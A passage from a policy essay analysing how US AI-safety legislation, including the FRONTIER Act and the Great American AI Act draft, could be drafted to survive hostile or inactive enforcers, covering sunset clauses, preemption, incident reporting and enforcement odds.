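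Congress is considering a broader bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect workers who reasonably believe they are reporting an AI security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* presents this clause as a way to stop an unfriendly department from blocking complaints indefinitely.

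A hostile department could get around this, according to the same essay, by issuing a hasty denial on day 170, so that the right to a new case in court never arises. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, has a similar 180-day clause. Under that law, once the department issues a final decision, the worker loses the chance to start a new case and can only ask an appeals court to review the department's record. Judges usually accept the department's findings of fact if reasonable evidence supports them, and a department that barely investigated would have produced most of that record itself.

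A rushed denial would at least put the administration's position in writing, as Asterisk says, but that would do little for the fired engineer. The bill could fix this by letting a worker go to court either after 180 days of silence or within 90 days of a denial, with the judge hearing the evidence afresh. Employers would object that a worker could lose before the department and then try again. But a careful denial should still end most weak claims, because few lawyers would take a case after reading one. The bill should also void any term in an employment contract that forces these disputes into private arbitration, because workers who had signed one could otherwise be kept out of court.

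## Put expiry dates on the right provisions

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If a law requiring incident reports expires, a company can stop reporting that day. Legislatures often fail to act, which normally leaves a law in force but lets one with a sunset clause lapse. A drafter should therefore ask whom inaction would favor before putting an expiry date on any provision.

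| What expires | If the legislature does nothing | Whom that favors |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on companies | Companies may stop complying | Opponents of the rule |
| An agency's power to enforce | The duty remains, but only states or private plaintiffs can enforce it | Opponents, unless others can sue |
| An exemption | The exempt companies have to comply | Supporters |
| Preemption of state law | States can enforce their own laws again | Supporters, in states that have such laws |

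Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 60% chance of supporting a rule when its expiry date arrives, and that their positions are independent. All three have to agree to renew it, which happens about 22% of the time (0.6³). Without an expiry date, repeal would require all three to oppose the rule, which happens about 6% of the time (0.4³), so the rule would survive about 94% of the time. The real gap is smaller, since one election can shift all three positions in the same direction.

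Expiry also does more damage than non-enforcement, because an unenforced duty remains law and a later official can enforce it. Federal law preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary statute expired, but companies no longer have to comply with the statute after that.

### How one objection ended chemical-site security rules

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Each site wrote its own security plan, much as a frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and inspectors were supposed to check every two years that the site followed it.

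Congress had extended the program four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two more years (Axios, 2023). A day before the program was due to expire, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected.

In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul argued that chemical companies would protect their plants anyway, because insurers required it and the owners didn't want to lose their investment. He complained that his committee had held no hearing since the last renewal on whether the program worked. He offered to let the program continue if the Senate also passed his unrelated bill on duplicated government programs, but Peters refused. The Senate could have passed the renewal by the ordinary route, which takes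 days of floor time, but it left for its August recess and the program expired. More than three years later, Congress still hadn't revived it.

According to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), the program had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the inspections found security gaps. At that rate, the lapse had prevented nearly 6,000 inspections by September 2026. Murray, the official in charge of chemical security, also wrote that the program had checked 9,000 names a month against the terrorist watchlist and would probably have caught somebody in the first four months of the lapse. But by her figures, the program had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years, so if those discoveries were evenly spread, the chance of at least one in four months was only about one in three.

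It is much harder to tell whether the sites became less secure. HSToday, a homeland security news site, pointed out that they no longer had to keep the tens of thousands of cameras, fences and other measures they had added. But the agency that ran the program told GAO it had never assessed the effects of the lapse. It had lost the power to collect the information, and it no longer kept its old inspection data in a form GAO could readily review. Paul may be right that companies would keep their fences, but expiry removed most of the evidence that could test his prediction.

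The agency would also have trouble restarting the program. It had 214 people working on chemical security in fiscal year 2024 and 52 a year later, after job cuts in 2025.

### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that only months before the deadline, almost everyone had expected a renewal, but Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025.

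CISA 2015 has been expired or close to expiring ever since. On 12 November 2025, Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, 2025), then let it lapse again for a few days. A law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September and covered the earlier gap retroactively (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). The next stopgap moved the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would add ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

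Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants the renewal to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In both cases, the expiry date let him demand concessions in exchange for renewal. Without one, he would have needed a majority to pass his own bills.

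The practical harm seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Congress could also repair the first gap retroactively, because the law shields companies from liability. A gap in a reporting duty would be much harder to repair that way, because punishing a developer for not reporting an incident when no law required it would be unfair and perhaps unconstitutional.

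Both laws had strong support from the businesses they affected. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the chemical program, and 35 business groups signed the latest letter on the cyber law. A duty to report embarrassing AI incidents would probably have fewer supporters when it was due to expire.

### Do expiry dates lead to better rules?

The case for sunset clauses is strong where legislators are likely to get things wrong. A computing threshold can become useless within a few years, and an expiry date gives legislators a reason to revisit it. Skeptics may also vote for a law they know will end. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen argues that expiring laws should be the rule in certain well-defined fields. He also warns of a "potential political dark side". For example, legislators can keep asking for favors from groups that need a law renewed.

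There is little evidence that expiry dates lead to careful revision. In many American states, agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them after a review. The Archbridge Institute concludes that the early reviews probably brought one-time gains by clearing out low-value agencies, but became routine as agencies learned to survive them. It still sees promise in putting expiry dates on individual regulations, which is closer to what someone drafting AI rules would do.

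An Israeli study described by Oxford Law Blogs (2017) found that most of the country's temporary laws expired, despite a common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. Sunset clauses can therefore end laws, but some of these laws presumably dealt with temporary problems, and the finding doesn't show that letting them expire improved the law.

The two federal lapses are discouraging too. The chemical program's deadline didn't produce the hearing Paul wanted, and the cyber law's has led to a string of short extensions. In May, seven months after the cyber law's original expiry date, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) noted that the act still didn't specifically address AI. Daniel thought the definitions should cover new threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another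 model on its answers.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) makes a different argument, that sunset reviews help a legislature assert itself against a dominant executive because an agency that ignores the legislature risks losing its authority. That threat should work on officials who value their agency's powers, but a hostile enforcer would be glad to lose them.

A bill can require the review without putting the rule at risk:

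> By 1 January 2031, and every three years afterward, the Office shall publish proposed amendments to this Act. Each chamber shall vote on them within 60 days. The duties in this Act continue unless the legislature changes them.

Legislators could still ignore the review or waive the vote, since a legislature can usually change its own procedures. An outdated rule would then stay in force, which is the main drawback of this approach. If the bill can't pass without an expiry date, ten years is much safer than three, because it outlasts two four-year terms. The duty to keep records should continue after the rest of the law expires, so that someone can still investigate earlier violations.

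### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

The best-known expiry date in the June 2026 draft would end its preemption of state laws after three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says this would force Congress "to remain engaged". If Congress did nothing, states would get their power back, so the expiry date favors them. The sponsors' summary gives no expiry date for the federal duties on developers. Once preemption ended, state laws would apply on top of those duties, which would then act more like a minimum than a maximum.

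When preemption expires, states probably wouldn't have to pass their laws again. Preemption blocks a state law from being applied but doesn't repeal it, and in *In re Rahrer* (1891) the Supreme Court held that Kansas could apply its existing liquor ban once Congress had removed a federal obstacle. A bill should still say that state laws resume automatically. It should also let states pass new laws during the three years of preemption, to take effect when it ends. Otherwise Illinois might have only audit rules written for the models of 2026 to apply in 2030.

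Other dates in the draft fit together less well. It authorizes funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If the bill became law in July 2027, the authorization would end in September 2029, about ten months before preemption did. Congress often funds programs whose authorization has run out, and the center could collect fees, so the gap might not matter.

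A greater risk is that the center would close. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would end the center's authorities after three years. Developers would still have to report incidents to the center and hire verifiers it licenses, but it might no longer have the power to take the reports or issue the licenses. The preemption of state laws would expire at about the same time, which limits the damage. But if Congress extended only the preemption, perhaps in a single line of a funding bill, states would still be blocked from acting and no working federal office would fill the gap.

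Temporary preemption can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly, sometimes after a lapse, and made it permanent in 2016. Opponents of AI preemption can't rely on a single senator to stop a renewal, because the cyber law's short extensions passed inside funding bills that most members felt they had to support.

Companies' expectations also matter. Suppose that preparing for the returning state laws would cost a developer $2 million, and being caught unprepared would cost it $10 million. Preparing makes financial sense only if the developer sees at least a 20% chance that preemption will end. If it sees a 10% chance, it won't prepare. When the deadline comes, an industry of unprepared companies can tell Congress that letting preemption lapse would cause chaos, and they will be partly right. A bill can reduce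 this problem by requiring developers to publish a plan for complying with state law a year before preemption ends.

### Tying preemption to federal performance

A fixed expiry date on preemption protects states only once it arrives. If a hostile official took over the center a month after the bill passed, states would have to wait almost three years for preemption to end. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A linked clause can apply that idea by ending preemption as soon as the federal government stops providing its share of the protection.

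Congress has written such clauses before. Federal workplace safety law leaves states free to act on any hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. Under a 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act, states generally can't adopt new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA conducts certain risk evaluations. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first, so the agency can't extend the pause by missing the deadline.

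An AI version has to cover federal duties that a court has blocked, that Congress hasn't funded, or that officials don't enforce. Lack of enforcement is the hardest to measure. Case counts are a poor measure with so few developers, and an official could satisfy one with a token case each year. It is better to measure routine work that the center should be doing whether or not anyone has broken the law:

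> Preemption under this Act ends if:
>
> (1) a court order prevents enforcement of the safety duties in this Act for more than 90 days;
>
> (2) the Center spends less than $50 million on technical staff and testing in a fiscal year; or
>
> (3) in two consecutive quarters, the Center fails to send the States a written technical review of at least 90% of incident reports within 30 days of receiving them.
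>
> A State may enforce its own law 60 days after it publishes a notice showing that one of these events has occurred. A developer may challenge the notice in court. Preemption does not resume unless Congress enacts it again.

The clause lets a state start the process because a hostile federal official would never certify the center's failure. GAO could supply the figures, but it shouldn't make the final decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give the head of GAO power to execute a law, because Congress can remove him. The clause requires two consecutive quarters because the center will receive few reports. If it receives four in a quarter, one late review lowers its on-time rate to 75%.

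A drafter can then test the clause by imagining an official who wants to keep states blocked while doing as little as possible.

| What the official might do | What happens | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same empty review for every report | Preemption continues | List what a review must contain, such as the cause, the severity and any missing evidence |
| Tell developers that hardly anything is reportable | The few remaining reports are easy to review | Send reports directly to states, and count incidents that the center wrongly excused |
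| Spend the money on unrelated testing | Preemption continues | Count only spending on the duties in the act |
| Agree to a court order freezing the duties | Preemption ends after 90 days | None needed |
| Catch up after a state publishes its notice | Preemption still ends | None needed |

Even the corrected clause would measure activity, not quality. An official could hire mediocre reviewers who fill in every required heading, and a court would probably accept their work. But states would at least have a file on every reported incident, which would help them enforce the federal duties themselves.

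The clause also gives companies a reason to want a working federal office, much as the 1984 hazardous waste law gave them a reason to want the EPA's rules finished on time. A developer that prefers one national rule would lose it if the center stopped working or a lawsuit froze the federal duties, so its lobbyists would have to press for competent reviews and adequate funding.

Developers will object that they could lose a uniform rule through no fault of their own and then spend months in court arguing over which state laws apply. The 60-day notice gives them some time, and the bill could rule out state penalties for anything they did before the notice period ended. They may also suspect that a president who preferred strict state laws would deprive the center of resources on purpose. That could happen, but the federal duties would remain in force and more officials would be free to enforce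 them.

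## Testing a whole bill against a hostile enforcer

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It is a revised version of the frontier safety provisions in the Great American AI Act, which they had released as a draft seven weeks earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is detailed enough for a drafter to go through line by line and mark each place where one official's inaction would defeat a duty.

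The bill has many admirers, but even a bill with excellent duties can depend heavily on the people who carry them out. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock, who had criticized the draft's preemption clause, calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was more reserved.

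The bill has moved slowly since July. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

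### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
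| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

As in Illinois, the auditor reports whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The IVO instead judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

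The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. The penalties are larger too. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day, and unlike the state penalties, this penalty applies to every frontier developer.

### Where the bill depends on an official

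The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, a single line in the definitions creates the office by letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint its head. The bill sets no qualifications, term or deadline for the appointment, and doesn't require the Senate's consent. The only funding it provides is from fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

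| Step | Official needed | If the official does nothing | Remaining remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody writes the rules, receives reports or licenses IVOs | Suits over each rule once it is late |
| Report on a new model | None | The duty binds from enactment | Anyone can check whether the report exists |
| Safety framework | None | Due after a year, without federal minimum standards | Suit to compel the late rule |
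| Yearly audit | None | Due after a year | Anyone can read the redacted report |
| 72-hour incident report | Under Secretary, to set up the reporting channel | Developers may have nowhere to report | Suit to compel a channel; a separate duty to tell law enforcement of imminent danger |
| IVO assessment | Under Secretary, to license an IVO | The duty never begins | Suit to compel licensing rules, but probably not a license |
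| Federal penalty suit | US attorney general | No federal case | Suit by a state that has opted in |
| State penalty suit | Under Secretary, to write opt-in rules; then a state attorney general | States may be unable to sue | A state opts in by letter and defends that in court |
| Emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | The model keeps running | General state law, such as public nuisance |
| Yearly incident summary | Under Secretary | Congress gets no summary | Suit to compel it, if someone has standing |
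| Preemption | None | State laws stay blocked | Congress amends the act |

The publication duties should largely survive a hostile enforcer. The bill itself lists nine topics that the framework must cover, so a developer couldn't wait for the Under Secretary's rule on minimum standards, which is due within 180 days of enactment. The yearly audit needs no license or federal approval. If a hostile official ignored both the framework and the audit, the documents should still appear, though perhaps nobody would punish a developer for a poor one.

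Incident reporting has the same gap as SB 53. A developer must file its 72-hour report "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary has to create within 180 days, and an official who never created it would leave developers with nowhere to report until someone with standing had sued and won. One sentence would avoid this:

> Until the Under Secretary establishes the mechanism, a developer shall send each report to the Attorney General and to every State attorney general who has asked in writing to receive reports.

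The largest gap is in state enforcement. Only a state attorney general who has "opted in" can sue, and states opt in "pursuant to the regulations promulgated by the Under Secretary". Another clause provides that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. An Under Secretary who never wrote them would miss no deadline and might exclude every state from enforcing the act. States could argue that a letter is enough when no regulations exist, and a court might agree, since Congress plainly wanted states to take part. But a developer would spend a year or more contesting this. The bill should let a state opt in by written notice, without any regulation.

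The IVO requirement takes effect one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of its plan is adequate. An official who wanted no IVOs could find a plausible reason to reject every applicant, and five or so very large developers would then never have to hire one.

Even a working IVO has limited power. A developer has two weeks to describe how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations and can be fined for not answering, but the penalty clause doesn't cover a developer that answers and then fixes nothing. The Under Secretary's licensing rules might be able to make the fixes mandatory, but that also takes a willing official.

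If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model but doesn't have to. The bill makes this the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on that ground. Sparing developers improvised orders from several agencies at once is a decent reason for this rule, but it also means that one unwilling cabinet member could stop the whole federal government from acting. A state might be able to pass an emergency law, since the bill's preemption clause covers only disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting.

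### Preemption needs nobody's help

Every federal safeguard in the bill needs at least some cooperation from an official before anyone pays a penalty, but the preemption clause needs no such cooperation. The clause has no start date, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, and unlike the clause in the June draft, it has no expiry date.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would lose SB 53's framework and reporting duties that day. The federal reporting channel would not be due until 28 August 2027, and federal safety frameworks would not be due until 1 March 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in June 2028, very large developers would have until June 2029 to hire one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are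 ready.

The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. The meaning of "new" is unclear. If it means obligations that a state creates after the act passes, SB 53 could survive. But the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the sponsors meant something else. A state could also argue that a law copying the federal duties word for word imposes nothing new, but it would be safer to expressly allow identical state laws, as the clause suggested earlier does.

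Preemption also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal framework and audit duties apply only to large developers. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue might have trained a model above the computing threshold but spent $900 million on AI development in three years. California now requires such a company to publish and follow a safety framework, but no government would under the July bill.

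### What the same officials could do on purpose

The checks so far assume that officials do nothing. Some of the bill's powers would let a hostile official do more damage by acting.

The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but can't lower them, which is the reverse of the one-way power suggested earlier for computing thresholds. Raising the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would free every company below the new threshold from federal duties, and preemption would still shield those companies from state regulation. The Under Secretary would have to take public comments and show that the new threshold covers the models that present catastrophic risk. A court could reject a bad explanation, but only if someone with standing sued.

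An Under Secretary could also license a lax IVO. The test of adequacy weighs benefits against risks, so generous assumptions about a model's benefits could justify almost any risk. The bill makes licensed IVOs, though not developers, immune from suits over catastrophes unless someone proves willful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the Under Secretary's guidelines can't be guilty of that.

The US attorney general could use the penalty clauses to block states' lawsuits against developers. In June the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would let the federal government freeze and override a state's suit, and the July text contains a version of that power. If California sues a developer and the attorney general then sues over the same violations, California's case must pause. It can resume only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

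For example, suppose California sues a developer that reported an incident 60 days late and faces a maximum penalty of $60 million. If the attorney general used the delaying tactic described earlier and then settled for $100,000 in a judgment that ended the claims, California's pause might never end. The bill doesn't require the attorney general to pursue the case diligently, so it also needs the protections suggested earlier for citizen suits.

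The bill also contains ordinary drafting mistakes that a developer's lawyers could exploit. The clause that blocks new state suits mistakenly cites the paragraph that authorizes states to sue. The list of IVO duties that carry a penalty appears to omit record-keeping because a citation is off by one letter and points to the paragraph on state opt-ins. Courts often correct such errors, but a successor who wanted five-year-old test records would rather not have to rely on that.

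### Trahan's revisions of November 2026

On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the update would turn preemption into a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive. A critic of the June draft had complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Nobody can tell how well the new clause works until the full text is released.

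Making the federal bill a floor for state law would repair more than any other single change. A state could enforce its own law without waiting for the Under Secretary's opt-in rules, and a federal suit under the act wouldn't automatically pause a state suit under state law. But much of the floor's effect depends on what "more protective" means. If only stricter state rules survive, a developer could argue that the federal act overrides both SB 53's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit requirement. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours, and Illinois's audit is about as strict as the federal one. The text should preserve any state requirement that a developer can meet while also obeying the federal one.

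Two other repairs are worth looking for in the new text. One is **a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary**, which would let senators reject a nominee who opposed the office's work. But a president could still leave the post empty or, after *Slaughter*, fire a good appointee. The other is **a power to issue corrective orders**, which could require a developer to fix a weakness before it became an emergency.

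| Step | With a federal floor | With a Senate-confirmed head | With corrective orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel never set up | State reporting continues | Somewhat less likely | No change |
| No IVO licensed | State audits continue | Somewhat less likely | No change |
| States unable to opt in | States enforce their own laws | Somewhat less likely | No change |
| Developer ignores its IVO | No change unless state law covers it | No change | Repaired if the official is willing |
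| Secretary issues no emergency order | No change | No change | An earlier order might prevent the emergency |

If only the Secretary or Under Secretary could issue a corrective order, a hostile administration would issue none. A bill could let a state attorney general ask a federal court for the same order after the IVO has found a serious weakness and 60 days have passed.

### The odds that nobody enforces

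A drafter can compare these versions by asking how likely it is that every possible enforcer ignores a serious violation until the time for suing runs out. The inputs are guesses. Assume that a hostile federal government stays inactive with probability 0.95, that all the states do so with probability 0.6, and that private plaintiffs do so with probability 0.5. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do nothing is

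0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.285

Excluding the states raises it to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The chance that somebody acts therefore falls from about 72% to about 53%.

The July bill does worse than this for many duties, because it gives private people no right to sue a developer. They would have to sue under an older law, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, and many violations wouldn't be covered. Without private plaintiffs, the chance that no one acts is 0.57 with the states as enforcers and 0.95 without them. The opt-in clause could determine which figure applies.

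The three groups also aren't independent. One court ruling could stop all of them, for instance by striking down the publication duties on free-speech grounds. If the chance of that is 20% and the earlier figures hold otherwise, the chance of total inaction is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.285 = 0.428

A lobbying campaign might persuade federal and state officials but not private plaintiffs. If it has a 30% chance of fully succeeding, the figure is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.285, or about 0.35.

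| Assumption | Chance that nobody enforces |
|---|---|
| All three can act, independently | 0.285 |
| 30% chance that lobbying stops all officials | 0.35 |
| 20% chance that a ruling stops everyone | 0.43 |
| States excluded | 0.475 |
| States excluded, and a 20% chance of the ruling | 0.58 |
| No private suits | 0.57 |
| No private suits and states excluded | 0.95 |

A bill needs duties that rest on different legal grounds, because adding enforcers does not protect it from the ruling. A court could then strike down the public report and leave the confidential report to the government in force. A severability clause, which the July text lacks, would help the confidential report survive.

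Lowering the chance of federal inaction from 0.95 to 0.85 would reduce the chance of total inaction from 0.285 to 0.255. The same reduction for private plaintiffs, from 0.5 to 0.4, would bring it down to 0.228. A drafter who expects a hostile president should therefore probably push for private suits and state powers before pushing for a better Under Secretary.

### How much durability is right?

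It is sometimes bad for a rule to survive, because a rule that hostile officials can't easily get rid of is also hard to remove for sensible officials who have noticed that it doesn't work.

People who want durable safety rules can see the problem with durability more easily in a law they dislike. In November 2026 a group of environmental-law scholars wrote to senators about a permitting bill. Their letter, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), objects to what they call "forever permits", which would protect gas-powered data centers and prolong the use of fossil fuels. It also objects that the bill's authors held no hearing or markup. A company would value such a permit because the next administration couldn't easily take it away, and a safety advocate values a self-executing duty for the same reason.

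**Entrenched mistakes** are the most general worry. Let q be the chance that a rule turns out to be a mistake, B the yearly loss if a good rule goes unenforced, and L the yearly cost of enforcing a bad one. Protecting the rule from officials is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × B > q × L, or q < B ÷ (B + L)

Suppose that leaving a good incident-reporting rule unenforced costs society $10 million a year, while enforcing a bad one wastes $2 million. Protecting the rule from a hostile enforcer makes sense unless the chance that it is a mistake exceeds 83%. For a rule that delays every new model until it passes a particular test, suppose the figures are $50 million and $100 million. The limit then falls to 33%, and a specific test for a fast-changing technology could easily be wrong more often than that. These numbers are invented, and the cost of not enforcing a good rule is especially hard to estimate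 because most of it comes from rare disasters. Even so, duties to report, publish and keep records probably deserve much stronger protection than duties to use a particular test.

The formula also ignores the legislature's ability to correct a bad rule. Most of the protections in the earlier sections preserve that ability because they bind officials but not legislators. The July bill partly works against correcting mistakes, since preemption is the provision that depends least on anyone's cooperation, and a mistake there would stop states from testing alternatives.

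Overlapping suits are a drawback of having several enforcers. Ten states could each seek up to $30 million from a developer that filed one report 30 days late, and nothing in the July text clearly limits the total to $30 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, reports that Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the bill for offering uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the effect of three similar statutes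 for a few large developers.

A bill can cap the combined penalties for one violation and send all suits over it to one court. It can also give the first state to sue 60 days to invite the others to join, after which the other states would have to accept the result if the court found it adequate. Developers would still pay more lawyers than they would under a single enforcer, and would sometimes face an official looking for headlines, but these drawbacks seem worth accepting.

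A harder objection is that **an elected government may be unable to change course**. Suppose a president wins after promising to stop enforcing frontier AI rules, and the president's party wins the House. If states and private plaintiffs keep enforcing the rules and 41 senators block repeal, voters get the opposite of the policy they chose. Saying that the government should repeal the law doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Senate's rules can make repeal almost impossible even for a majority.

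A bill could guarantee each new president one quick vote on repealing it. If the president asked for repeal during the first year in office, each chamber would have to vote within 60 days, by simple majority and without a filibuster. The rules would then survive neglect but not a clear decision against them. Supporters would give up a lot, since a narrow majority could end the law and either chamber could change the procedure later. The president would also keep ordinary discretion over federal cases, but couldn't end the law for everyone without a recorded vote.

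The rules would still be somewhat hard for voters to undo, particularly in states that keep their own laws. No drafting will satisfy people who think a national election should settle AI policy everywhere.

The last objection is that a later official could turn a bill's powers against developers. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, an article on a different federal draft, raises the question of whether a new administration could "weaponize" that draft's audits and enforcement. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders raise the same question. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning the developer if the danger seems too imminent to wait. The order can last 45 days, and courts can review it only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

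The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk offers little protection. It is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a disaster that is years away, as long as the risk of it exists now. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably describe most powerful models that way, and could block a release in the month a favored rival launched its own. The Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order, but the first might be enough to punish the company.

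A bill can therefore make duties hard to suspend when they give officials little to abuse, as a duty to publish a framework does. Discretionary powers, such as an emergency power, should be easy to check. The bill could define a risk as "imminent" if it is likely to cause harm within 90 days unless someone intervenes, and let a provisional order last seven days unless a judge extends it. Requiring the Secretary to publish the order within a day, with sensitive details removed, would make favoritism harder to hide. Daily fines need a similar limit, such as requiring the court to compare the proposed penalty with those for other developers.

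These checks would slow the government down in a real emergency, when a judge might need longer than seven days to understand the evidence. Even with them, a hostile Secretary could stop a safe model for a week. Any order that works quickly enough to contain a dangerous model carries that risk, so a drafter who wants the power in the bill has to accept it.
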